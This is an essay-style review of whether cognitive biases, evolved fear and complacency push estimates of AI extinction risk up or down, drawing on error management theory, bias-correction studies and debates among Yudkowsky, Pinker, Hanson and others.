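Much of the evidence for complacency comes from measuring what people will pay or do. In Yudkowsky's best-known example of scope neglect, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. These people cared far too little about the number of birds, but they hadn't misjudged any probability. Critch concedes that such intuitive judgements could overestimate the danger from AI as well as underestimate it, but he stresses underestimates because he thinks they do more to increase the risk of extinction.

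One reply is that people can be too complacent even if their estimates are right. Price (2023) complains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook a basic rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. A commentator who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and dismisses it breaks this rule. The remedy is to lower the threshold for taking precautions, not to change the 1% estimate.

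A bolder reply is that reluctance to act distorts belief. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), discusses an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people in that situation fear looking foolish, but mistake that fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. He suspects that people make the same mistake about AI, so embarrassment leads them to estimate a low probability.

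Katja Grace (2021), who also led the survey of AI researchers, accepts that embarrassment makes discussion more nonchalant and advises people to adjust for it. She doubts that it paralyses them and expects concern to grow as evidence accumulates, though more slowly than it should. However, her account of the experiment supports Yudkowsky on the main point, because people's beliefs changed as well as their behaviour. The original experimenters thought that calm company stopped people from seeing the smoke as a danger at all, and those who stayed reportedly said that it probably wasn't smoke.

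The direction of this effect depends on the people around you. Critch recalls that in 2018 getting academics to acknowledge extinction risk from AI was "like pulling teeth", because they feared looking weird. Pinker reports the opposite, a pressure to sound alarmed. Both could be right about different groups, and someone surrounded by alarmed colleagues may overestimate the risk from AI for the same reason the students underestimated the risk they faced.

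### What goes on the list

Roy-Stang and Davies offer the broadest survey, covering about twenty biases that might affect decisions about AI safety. Normalcy bias could lead people to expect no great disruption, and the ostrich effect, a tendency to avoid bad news, could lead developers to ignore signs that a project is unsafe. Other biases could push estimates of risk either way. People who follow the crowd will adopt whichever view of AI prevails among their peers, and repeated headlines about doom can mislead as easily as repeated assurances from companies. Roy-Stang and Davies draw no general conclusion about optimism and pessimism because they find that people vary so much. Much of the review is a set of predictions about how these biases affect judgements about AI, and they propose many experiments to test them.

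Researchers have identified more than 200 biases, so anyone choosing among them can assemble a long list that points in either direction. Roy-Stang and Davies looked for biases that might distort thinking about unprecedented catastrophes, and found several that would only lower estimates but none that would only raise them. People who argue that biases inflate estimates of AI risk rely heavily on negativity bias, but it does not appear in Roy-Stang and Davies's review, Critch's list or Yudkowsky's chapter.

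A forum post, *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, describes another upward pressure on risk estimates that the lists omit. When researchers can study a possible catastrophe closely, they often find reasons to worry less about it, but when they can't, they stay worried. The post contrasts climate change, which researchers can study with data and tested models, with AI, for which they have had much less evidence. The lack of precedent that is supposed to make people underestimate AI risk could therefore also lead them to overestimate it.

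Critch explains his selection by saying that overestimating a technology's risks would be a separate problem, because society would lose the technology's benefits, but that overestimation does not seem to be holding AI development back. He is applying the smoke detector principle, which makes sense for a team deciding whether to release a powerful system. But a forecaster who followed it, and checked only for biases that make estimates too low, would tend to overestimate the risk.

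## The case that bias arguments give no direction

Someone could accept most of the evidence on both sides and still not change any estimate of AI risk. On this third view, biases probably distort people's estimates, but nobody knows enough about them to tell whether their combined effect makes an estimate too high or too low. A forecaster who lowers an estimate to correct for evolved fear, or raises it to correct for complacency, is therefore guessing.

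Much of the support for this view comes from people who were not defending it. Haselton and Nettle were explaining human biases in general, not attitudes to AI. Yudkowsky thinks AI is very dangerous, but he ends his chapter on bias with a warning that applies equally to people who share that view.

### One theory, two predictions

Haselton and Nettle begin with two proverbs that give opposite advice, "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained". People seem to live by both. They call someone who does so a paranoid optimist, meaning a person who is quick to suspect harm from outside but confident about what their own efforts can achieve.

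Error management theory explains both the suspicion and the confidence. The suspicion has the same source as the walker's readiness to jump at sticks. The confidence comes from situations where failure did little harm. An ancestor who went hunting and caught nothing often lost little, while one who stayed at home could miss a meal.

Haselton and Nettle cite some evidence of this split. An analysis of more than 70 studies from nine countries found that people tend to think their own lives are getting better but that life in their country is getting worse. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

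Whether the theory predicts fear or optimism about AI therefore depends on what kind of problem AI is for the person judging it. AI is an outside threat to someone who reads about it in the news and has no say in how companies build it, but a project under their own control to an engineer who trains it and can switch it off. Most of the public are like the passengers in the car study, and the engineers are like the drivers. This comparison still doesn't show that the public overrates the danger, because the passengers only lost their optimism.

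Paranoia and optimism can also affect a single estimate. Haselton and Nettle predict that in a simulated epidemic, people would be too afraid that others were infectious and too confident in their own precautions. Suppose people think about AI the same way, and a catastrophe happens only if an AI tries to seize control and human safeguards fail. If the true chances are 20% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A paranoid optimist might double the first number to 40%, halve the second to 25%, and still get 10%. Slightly different errors would make the estimate too high or too low.

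The theory is also flexible enough to fit results that seem to contradict it. People underestimate their chances of health problems, and Haselton and Nettle admit that this at first looks like the opposite of what they should predict. They interpret it as overconfidence in people's own efforts to stay healthy. They may be right, but someone could explain any result about AI the same way, by attributing overestimates of the risk to AI being an outside threat and underestimates to overconfidence about controlling it.

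### Diagnosing the other side

Pinker, in *Doomsday not coming*, compares the fear that AI will annihilate us to the Y2K scare, when people expected computers to fail at the start of 2000. He says the scare is a reminder that people are prone to "techno-apocalyptic delusions". One critic, in turn, accused Pinker of normalcy bias because he treated the minor role of biological weapons since the 1972 ban as a reason to think they will never threaten human survival. Another, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), wrote that Pinker appeals to everyone's need for reassurance, in this case about nuclear war and climate change.

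Some of these diagnoses concern motives. After Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, attacked Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* in Salon, Pinker replied in an email published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He said that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning people about AI, and that a book dismissing the threat endangered that career. The same kind of charge could be made against Pinker, since an author known for arguing that the world is improving also has a reputation to protect. Both motives could be real, but neither affects whether an AI will escape its makers' control.

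Besides making the charge, Pinker argued in the email that nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, a standard example of an AI that does terrible harm while pursuing a trivial goal. That is a claim about engineering, and people can dispute it without discussing anyone's career. He also defended quoting the writer Eric Zencey on how seductive it is to believe that one lives in the last days. Zencey had told him that being seductive "doesn't make it wrong", and Pinker agreed. So the quotation may explain why some people like warnings of doom, but it gives no reason to think the warnings are false.

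Yudkowsky warns that every true idea that makes you uncomfortable will seem to match at least one psychological error. He advises anyone who suspects an opponent of bias to start by showing which important facts the opponent has got wrong. If there are none, he asks why the psychology matters. Critics might call a novel about an asteroid strike a symptom of its author's inability to cope with modern technology, but someone would still have to study astronomy and the historical record to find out how often asteroids hit the Earth.

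Knowing about biases can even make people worse at changing their minds. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading both sides made their original views more extreme. Politically knowledgeable students were more prone to these errors because they knew more that they could use against unwelcome arguments.

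People can also use a list of biases to attack other people's arguments. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, from Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this scepticism to herself too. She was delighted with the finding and said she was going to use it all the time.

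He thinks some accusations are harder to misuse than others. Someone who accuses a forecaster of putting too much faith in a detailed story will naturally list the details that make it unlikely, and other people can check them. An accusation of evolved fear or normalcy bias doesn't lead to a list like this.

### What a justified correction needs

People sometimes correct for a bias successfully, or at least have good grounds for trying. People who appraise public projects have a demonstrated tendency to be too optimistic, so the British government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias advises them to adjust their estimates using data from past or similar projects. Where such data are missing, the guidance provides standard percentages to add to costs and timetables for different types of project.

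Officials know which direction this correction should go, because they know that the estimates tend to be too optimistic. Analysts can calculate its size from finished projects. It applies to a specific group, the people whose past estimates supplied the data.

A correction also has to allow for any adjustments forecasters have already made. The UK Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that a measured bias of 20% does not mean that forecasters underestimated costs by 20%. The figure leaves out the contingency allowance, which is money set aside for surprises. Suppose planners estimate that a railway will cost £100 million and set aside another £15 million, and the final bill is £120 million. The measured bias is 20%, but the planners are only £5 million short. If they had added 20% to the full £115 million, they would have budgeted £138 million,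 which is £18 million too much.

Nobody can calculate a similar correction for estimates of human extinction, because there are no past cases to compare with the forecasts. Researchers can measure how accurately different groups forecast smaller events, but this is only indirect evidence of how accurately they judge the risk of extinction.

The group matters because people don't join the debate at random. Suppose 1,000 equally careful people study the arguments about AI and reach estimates from 1% to 30% that differ only because of honest mistakes. Those with the highest estimates are the most likely to become risk specialists, and those with the lowest may feel most comfortable building AI. The specialists' average will be too high and the developers' too low, even though no bias pushed anyone's estimate up or down. In reality, some of the differences will reflect better reasoning. A specialist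 may be more worried because they understood something others missed, and we can't tell from their choice of career whether they did.

A single correction for "human bias" would also ignore differences in people's motives. Developers earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to think it is safe, but warnings about its power can also make their products sound impressive. Some people join AI companies because they are worried and want to make the technology safer. Risk specialists may find it easier to attract funding and attention if the danger seems large, but they lose credibility if they exaggerate. Most members of the public have no such incentives, but they have little reason to work out a careful number and depend heavily on what the news covers.

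It is also hard to know whether an estimate already includes a correction. People who forecast AI risk have often read about negativity bias and overconfidence. One forecaster might start at 20%, halve it to allow for their dread, and report 10%. Another might report 10% without any adjustment. A reader who halved both estimates would correct the first one twice.

Experiments suggest that people easily make corrections they don't need. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, argue that people correct for the bias they think they have, whatever its real size. In one of their experiments, 56 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final-year exams. The speaker had either praised Ohio State's students or compared them unfavourably with those at the rival University of Michigan. Some students had good reason to read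 carefully, because they thought the exams might start the following year. Without further instructions, these careful readers supported the exams about equally whichever speaker they read. Among careful readers told not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them, the unpleasant speaker was more persuasive than the pleasant one, because they had corrected for a bias they didn't have.

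The experiment had only about seven students in each condition, so it is weak evidence on its own. Petty and colleagues separately analysed the sessions they ran after Michigan had beaten Ohio State's undefeated football team. In those sessions, the instruction to be fair had no effect. They suggest people may not correct for a strong dislike that they feel is justified.

Corrections for bias can be unpredictable. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 review in which the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke found studies where people warned about a bias removed it completely, corrected too little or too much, or didn't correct at all. *Overcorrection*, a paper on discarding information, describes a study of two job candidates with equally good references. One also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant, and participants rated that candidate higher. Readers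 who discover that an alarming article about AI was nonsense might similarly end up less worried than they were before they read it.

### Illustration: an alarm that sounds too easily

An invented example shows why an over-sensitive alarm is not a reason to lower an estimate. Suppose a detector sounds for 99% of real threats, but also in 50% of harmless cases. Suppose also that 2% of the situations it meets are real threats. In 10,000 situations, we would expect these results:

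| | Detector sounds | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat (200 cases) | 198 | 2 |
| Harmless (9,800 cases) | 4,900 | 4,900 |

The detector sounds 5,098 times, and 198 of these alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of a threat from 2% to 3.9%. It stays silent 4,902 times, and two of these cases are threats, so silence lowers the probability to 0.04%. An alarm roughly doubles the odds of a threat, while silence divides them by about 50.

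If fear of AI came from a detector like this, a frightened person should raise their estimate slightly, because the probability of a threat would be higher after an alarm than before it, even though about 96% of alarms would be false. Evolved over-sensitivity is a reason to give fear little weight, and people who have given it too much should lower their estimates. Someone who began at 2% and let dread alone push them to 20% has treated the alarm as multiplying the odds by about 12, and should lower their estimate to 3.9%.

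Evolution never built a detector for AI. If we had one that worked, feeling calm would be very reassuring, which should trouble people who think we underestimate AI risk. But if the alarm is equally likely to sound whether AI is dangerous or harmless, feeling afraid or calm is not evidence about the risk, and the probability stays at 2%.

Fear should lower our estimate of AI risk only if people feel it more often toward harmless AI than toward dangerous AI. This is possible, since people might fear clumsy humanoid robots and feel at ease with a helpful program that secretly pursues its own goals. But someone would have to show that fear works this way, and the fact that false alarms did our ancestors little harm does not show it.

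### Illustration: two biases of unknown size

In a second invented example, a forecaster puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that fear has inflated those odds by a factor between 1 (no effect) and 5, and that complacency has deflated them by another factor between 1 and 5.

If fear had its maximum effect and complacency had none, we should divide the odds by 5. This gives 1 to 45, or about 2%. In the opposite case we should multiply them by 5, which gives 5 to 9, or about 36%. Even with a limit on the size of each bias, the corrected estimate of the risk of catastrophe could lie anywhere between these values.

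The example assumes, for convenience, that the two biases are equally strong when measured in odds. No experiment supports this assumption. If fear could inflate the odds up to tenfold but complacency could at most halve them, the range would run from about 1% to 18%.

Even when the biases seem to cancel out, uncertainty about them can change the average. Suppose the extremes of 2% and 36% are equally likely. Their average is 19%, nearly twice the original estimate of 10%, because multiplying the odds by 5 adds about 26 percentage points, while dividing them by 5 removes only about 8. Extreme cases are less likely if the two biases vary independently. If each factor is spread evenly between 1 and 5 on a logarithmic scale, so that a factor between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4, the average is about 11.5% and the median is still 10%.

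Estimates above 50% would fall instead of rising. Under the same assumptions, an original estimate of 90% would drop to about 88.5%. For a low estimate, the average rises only if the forecaster's number is our only evidence. Someone with independent evidence that the risk is very small should give a less reliable 10% estimate less weight, which could bring their final estimate below 10%.

### Is this an excuse for doing nothing?

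Critics of the third view can object that it lets people ignore biases that psychologists have firmly established. They can also point out that anyone who leaves the 10% estimate unchanged is acting as if the biases cancel out, and has no more evidence for that than for any other net effect.

The second point is right, and defenders of the view should accept it. If they don't know the direction or size of the bias, they should widen the range around 10% and use the whole range when deciding what to do. A wider range can justify a precaution that the original estimate did not. In the last example, someone who would act only above 11% should now act, even though no one has shown that people underestimate the risk.

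People can reduce some of the errors that known biases cause without knowing which way those biases push their estimates overall. A forecaster can write down each step of a scenario and estimate its probability separately, or look as hard for mistakes in comforting arguments as in frightening ones. Yudkowsky similarly concludes that knowing about biases is better than not knowing, even though the knowledge can be misused.

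Practice seems to help more than a general warning. In one experiment Yudkowsky describes, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to factual questions. The right answer fell outside the range 34% of the time, when it should have done so 2% of the time. After the researchers showed them their scores and explained the problem at length, this fell to 19%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, SamiM cites a study in which a 30-minute video reduced three biases by 19%, including the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself, and a 60-minute game worked better.

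Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once you know it happened. Telling people to avoid the bias made almost no difference. Researchers asked people whether a city had been negligent in failing to guard against a flood. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% said the city was negligent. Of those the researchers had also told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% said so.

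Training of this kind depends on questions with known answers, so it can't directly test whether someone's estimate of extinction risk is right. But a biased estimate can still contain useful information. Haselton and Nettle note that men in the courtship studies overestimated women's sexual interest but agreed almost perfectly with women on which behaviours showed more of it. AI forecasters might likewise be wrong about the size of the risk but right that rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress. If a bias multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, it makes both estimates wrong but leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged.

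## Do unequal costs distort beliefs or only actions?

Lowering an estimate of AI risk because of error management theory assumes that unequal costs distorted people's beliefs, but the theory doesn't require this. The walker in the snake example can jump while knowing that the thing is almost certainly a stick. If selection only made people quick to take precautions, their probability estimates could still be accurate, and the theory would be no reason to adjust them.

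### Biased behaviour and biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, call behaviour biased if, over many occasions, someone makes one type of error more often than the other. They call beliefs biased if those beliefs depart systematically from those of an ideal reasoner who applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence. They set aside a looser sense in which any lopsided belief is biased, because doubting that the next Pope will be a talking horse would then count as a bias.

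Their running example is the actor George Clooney meeting women in a bar. Suppose he knows that 2% of them would welcome an approach. Suppose also that he minds a missed opportunity so much more than a slap that he will approach anyone with more than a 1% chance of being receptive. He then approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time. His behaviour is biased because all his errors are of one type, but his beliefs are accurate.

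The minimum belief a person needs before acting follows from the same rule as the snake example. If p is the probability of a threat and z is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, the person should act when

p > 1 / (1 + z).

When a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 2%. The threshold falls fastest when this ratio, z, is small. Raising z from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 50% to about 17%, while raising it from 5 to 20 only lowers the threshold to about 5%.

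Real people don't always choose the better option, so McKay and Efferson also modelled someone who chooses it more reliably when more is at stake. In the case they plot, this person takes the precaution 90% of the time only once the probability they give the threat reaches about 1.7 times the level at which the precaution becomes the better option. That probability must be 87% instead of 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 8% instead of 5% when a miss is 20 times as bad.

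This calculation involves no distorted beliefs. It applies expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. McKay and Efferson therefore suspect that much of what error management theorists present as biased thinking is only biased behaviour. They point out that needless coughing, for example, doesn't imply a misjudgment.

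### One vote, two beliefs

The same behaviour can come from very different beliefs. Suppose Ana puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% and supports a strict safety law whenever the risk is above 2%. Ben puts the risk at 60% but supports the law only when it is above 50%. They both vote for the law. They would also react alike to new evidence, because each one's odds of catastrophe are about 1.5 times the odds at their threshold. Both would still support the law if the evidence cut their odds by a quarter, and both would oppose it if the evidence halved them.

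If the evidence supports 3%, Ana's belief is right and Ben's is far too high. If someone saw only their votes, decided that humans overreact to threats and told both to lower their estimates, Ana's would get worse. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to ask for their probabilities or watch them make a decision with a different threshold. For example, if it makes sense to stop saving for retirement once the risk passes 30%, Ben will stop and Ana won't.

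The problem gets worse because p is not the only belief involved. A person also has a view of how lopsided the costs are, and may be unsure whether they are lopsided at all. Let q be the probability that a miss costs z times as much as a false alarm, and suppose the two costs are otherwise equal. McKay and Efferson's model then implies that the person should act when

p > 1 / (2 + q × (z − 1)).

Someone who is certain that missing a real threat is 49 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the threat's probability is above 2%. The same threshold applies to someone who sees a 50% chance that a miss is 97 times as bad and a 50% chance that the two errors are equally bad. People become more cautious when they raise their estimate of the threat's probability, of the chance that a miss is worse, or of how much worse it would be, and a large enough rise in one can outweigh a fall in the others.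 Public support for slowing AI down therefore doesn't show that the public overestimates the probability of danger, since supporters may simply think there is more to lose.

To detect a distorted belief, researchers need either a situation in which accurate and inaccurate beliefs lead to different behaviour, or two groups who judge the same evidence. McKay and Efferson cite a 1982 experiment by Abbey, in which hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the woman than female observers did, so it seems that not all of them judged the evidence perfectly. But the difference may not reflect distorted beliefs, because men and women may have started with different expectations justified by their own experience. AI researchers who read the same papers and give very different estimates could defend those estimates in the same way.

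### Why selection might distort a belief

People do sometimes misperceive threats, as the experiments on approaching sounds show. McKay and Efferson ask why selection would produce such an error. Expecting a rock too early helps only someone who would otherwise duck too late. Someone who judged its arrival accurately and habitually ducked early would do better still.

An accurate belief is also more useful, because people draw on the same belief for many decisions, each with its own threshold. With his belief at 60%, Ben votes the right way but makes the wrong choice about his pension. A distorted belief is worth having only if an accurate one is unavailable or too hard to form, for instance because the brain would need too much extra circuitry. McKay and Efferson point out that Haselton and Nettle rely on this assumption without mentioning it.

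Nobody has established what the constraint is. Perhaps getting better at one kind of judgement makes the brain worse at others. But evolutionary psychologists usually hold that the mind consists of specialised parts, in which case selection could improve each part separately.

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues similarly distinguish biases in cognition from biases in outcomes. They argue that outcome biases are suboptimal, while cognitive biases can be optimal. A distorted belief can lead to the best action if something else in the decision compensates for it, as Ben's high threshold does when he votes. They want researchers to study how the mechanisms behind behaviour limit what selection can achieve. They also warn that evidence will be hard to collect, because cognitive biases are part of subjective experience.

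Johnson and colleagues propose four constraints. A biased belief might take less energy to produce or use, and it might allow a faster response. It might also have been easier to evolve, because the brain already contained most of the machinery. Finally, if every small step from a biased belief towards an accurate one did harm, no population would have evolved the accurate belief, even if it would have been better off with it.

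Johnson and colleagues give these as reasons why distorted beliefs could have evolved, but do not measure any of them. They also apply to some judgements more than others. Speed matters when someone has to dodge a rock, but much less when a forecaster can spend a month estimating a probability and write down every step. A quick sense of threat could still influence the forecaster's starting estimate. The theory implies only that this is possible, so showing that it happens would require evidence about forecasters.

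Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, argue that an evolutionary reason for a belief doesn't make the believer rational. If Ben's ancestors survived because they overestimated danger, that doesn't make his 60% any more reasonable. Boudry and colleagues contrast such overestimation with fastening a seat belt, which people do without believing that they are about to crash. It would be very uncharitable to take seat belts for a sign of paranoia.

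Fox (2024) suggests that people may inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand, rather than a fixed bias. Their biases would then reflect their own experience and learning. If Fox is right, there may be no single inherited distortion to subtract from everyone's estimate of AI risk.

### What happens when one error costs more

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, compared the effects of costs and of a supposed evolved bias. In a Zurich laboratory, 670 people played a game about guessing whether a hidden state was red or blue. They knew that red had a one in three chance, and each guesser received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions either error cost 6 Swiss francs, while in others guessing blue when the state was red cost 12.

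Doubling the cost of that one error raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. This increase of 42 percentage points was slightly smaller than the 47 points expected from a perfect player, who works alone and makes the best guess given accurate beliefs. Red is the better guess when its probability is above 50% if the two errors cost the same, or above 33% if one costs twice as much. The probability of red is 43% after a hint of red and 25% after a hint of blue. A perfect player would therefore never guess red when the costs were equal, and would guess it only after a hint of red, or about 47% of the time, when they weren't. The real players guessed red more often than this in both cases.

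Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger an evolved readiness to detect hidden agents. In some sessions, the instructions for the red state said "we will punish you" or "we will reward you" instead of saying that the player's income would fall or rise. The wording had no detectable effect on guesses. The researchers admit it may have been too weak to activate the bias, so the experiment is stronger evidence that costs matter than it is that evolved biases don't matter.

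In their mathematical model, there is also a limit to how much harm a distorted belief can do. Unless the bias is strong, people who keep receiving evidence usually move towards the truth, although the bias stops them from reaching it. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe arrives slowly and is hard to interpret.

### Does severity raise a stated probability?

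The experiment in Zurich measured choices. An estimate of AI risk is a stated probability, so it matters more whether people assign higher probabilities to worse events.

Early experiments had conflicting results. In 1965, Pruitt and Hoge had people watch 24 flashes from two lights and then estimate the chance that the next flash would come from a particular light. People gave lower estimates when a flash from that light would lose them money. But they may have doubted that an experimenter would take their money, and so expected the other light to flash.

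Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) ran a cleaner test in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*. They showed people online pictures of an orchard made of 2,236 coloured cells, in which yellow cells stood for trees with bad apples. Some people read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that a farmer's young daughter kept picking fruit there. Others read that the bad apples were only sour. Both groups saw the same three pictures, with under 5%, half, and over 90% of the cells yellow, and estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random.

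Harris and colleagues found that people who read about poison gave higher estimates than people who read about sour apples. The result appeared among 73 people, again among 100 new people, and a third time in a study of 227 people that used different colours and proportions. The effect was small. Their statistics imply that poison raised the average answer by about five percentage points in the first study and about three in the other two. People also made larger errors unrelated to severity. In the first two studies, those who read about sour apples put the chance at 13% on average when under 5% of the trees were bad.

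Harris also ran two experiments that did not appear in the paper. In these, a plane had to drop a bomb over a landscape divided by a river, with either a crowded city or empty fields on both sides. People gave about the same probability of hitting land in both cases. One difference from the orchard is that nobody in this story could prevent the harm, whereas the farmer might keep his daughter away from the trees. Underestimating a danger does harm only if a better estimate would have changed what someone did.

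To test this explanation, Harris and colleagues gave 192 people the poison story with different endings. In one, the farmer had tried everything and could not keep his daughter out. In the other, he wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. Estimates were about three points higher when the farmer still had a decision to make. Fear of the poison doesn't easily explain this, because the poison was equally deadly in both versions.

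A final study asked 205 people about debris falling from training aircraft. Severity raised their estimates when the air force could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. The difference between those two results was not statistically significant, so the evidence that control matters comes mainly from the fence study.

These stories may have changed what people believed or only what they reported. An experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999) suggests that unequal costs can affect beliefs. Pairs of people bargained over a used truck and privately wrote down their guesses of each other's limits. The guesses leaned in the direction that suited the guesser, even though opponents never saw them. When the opponents revealed their limits, some people stuck to their own figures and concluded that the opponents were lying.

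Severity may also affect how people interpret words such as "likely". Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people sometimes assigned higher numbers to such words when the event was severe, while Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found the opposite. Listeners may also suspect that a doctor who says "possibly" is softening bad news, and so take the word to mean a higher probability. Surveys that ask for AI risk as a number avoid this problem.

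According to research described in *To risk or not to risk*, generally anxious people see bad events as both more severe and more likely than calm people do. But this difference doesn't show which group is more accurate.

The orchard studies offer some support for lowering estimates of AI risk. An AI catastrophe would be extremely severe, and forecasters know that governments and companies may act on their answers, so the conditions that raised estimates in the orchard studies are present. But participants answered in steps of five percentage points, so we can't tell whether severity would turn an estimate of 1% into 4% or into 1.1%. The effect also seems to depend on whether someone can still act, so it looks more like a response to present stakes than a fixed bias inherited from our ancestors.

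### Counting the stakes twice

Suppose an AI catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution. Someone can correctly allow for this by keeping an accurate probability of catastrophe and taking the precaution when it is above 2%, or by multiplying the odds by 49 and taking the precaution when the resulting probability is above 50%. Both rules lead to the same decisions.

It is a mistake to raise the probability estimate and also lower the threshold for acting because the stakes are high. If someone believes a catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, acting whenever its probability is above 2% already accounts for that difference. If they also multiply the odds of catastrophe by 49, they will act whenever the accurate odds are better than 1 to 2,401, a probability of about 0.04%. They are then behaving as if the catastrophe were 2,401 times as bad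 as the precaution.

Two people can easily make a milder version of this mistake between them. A forecaster thinks the evidence supports 0.5%, but reports 2.5% to be on the safe side. A minister with a 2% threshold for acting then orders the precaution, but would not have done so if the forecaster had honestly reported 0.5%. The minister cannot tell that the forecaster already allowed for the stakes.

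*Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, a modelling study, found that members of large groups should avoid leaning strongly towards the safer response, even when one error is worse than the other, because doing so would often start a false cascade, in which people act on one another's mistakes. If everyone in a community rounds their estimate up for safety and treats the others' estimates as evidence, people could become much more worried than the facts justify.

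If natural selection raised people's estimates of threats to account for the harm of missing one, then people who also set a low threshold for acting are counting that harm twice. They should lower their estimates or raise their thresholds. But if evolved caution affects only the threshold, lowering the estimate adds an error.

### Caution as a policy

Many people who work on AI safety don't claim that a catastrophe is likely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the interviewer Robert Long says their official position is that there is a small chance AI could matter a great deal, so people had better work on it. This argument is about how likely a catastrophe must be to justify action, so it could be right even if most people's estimates of the risk are too high.

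Johnson and colleagues list similar arguments from other fields. In 2003, Pacala and colleagues concluded that society's alarms about environmental harm were not sensitive enough, because inaction could cost much more than action. Tetlock argued in 1998 that it is better for a state to err by overestimating a rival's hostility than by assuming goodwill and getting attacked. Pinker's example of the mythical "missile gap" shows that overestimating a rival can be expensive too.

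Hanson accepted the logic of acting on small probabilities. He imagined that powerful AI could arrive suddenly in any year, with an average wait of two centuries. That would make the chance for next year 1 in 200, and he commented, "Half-a-percent is pretty high, I guess we better do something." But he rejected the premise of a sudden arrival because he expected AI to advance in many small steps that would give people time to react. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, a view that progress since 2019 has made very hard to defend.

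Some of his points about the harm from false alarms do not depend on that forecast. Money and talent spent on an imaginary problem cannot go to real ones, and they may achieve more if used later, when people know what they are dealing with. Hanson compares very early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. A law that slows AI would also delay any medical treatments that AI would have helped discover. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightened people often neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of precautions, which leads to harmful overreactions in private life and politics.

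Hanson worries that early alarms will make people ignore later ones, and he uses space travel as an example. For fifty years, he says, enthusiasts have insisted that the time to colonise space is now. People have learned to dismiss them, and may keep doing so after the time really comes.

Lost credibility can make a false alarm much more harmful, as an invented case shows. Ana's threshold of 2% is correct if a miss does 49 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Suppose each false alarm also has a 10% chance of making people ignore the next warning, which has a 20% chance of being about a real and equally serious threat. The expected extra harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × 49, or about 1 unit, which doubles the harm of a false alarm. Ana's threshold should then rise to nearly 4%. Her estimate of the risk is still 3%, but she should no longer support the law.

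This problem remains when the stakes are higher, because ignoring a warning then also does more harm. Under these assumptions, the threshold never falls below about 2%, however bad the catastrophe. People who want to act on a one-in-a-million chance therefore have to show that their warning won't make others ignore the next one.

Hanson also describes a way of giving warnings that does less damage to credibility. An engineer who says a pipe could break and ought to be fixed keeps people's trust if the pipe holds, while one who says it will break soon loses it. Someone who reports an honest 3% and explains the stakes separately is like the first engineer. But Hanson doubts that experts can keep a message this careful once a cause becomes popular, because even if a hundred experts all add the right caveats, they can't control what 100,000 fans say.

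## Do evolved alarm and the pull of bad news raise estimates of AI risk?

Fear may influence a forecaster's estimate even if the stakes don't. AI might set off an evolved alarm, or constant bad news might frighten people even if AI looks nothing like an ancient threat. Researchers have studied both possibilities, but mostly by measuring attention, worry or agreement. Few have asked people for a probability.

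### Snakes, flowers and guns

Animals learn some fears more easily than others. Around 1990, the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed videos of frightened monkeys to lab-raised rhesus monkeys that had never met a snake. They edited the videos so that the same display of fear seemed to be about either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version learned to fear snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not learn to fear flowers. Mineka and Arne Öhman later argued that people have a similar fear system, which evolution has prepared for a few ancient dangers. By that account, people would learn to fear a data centre less easily than a snake.

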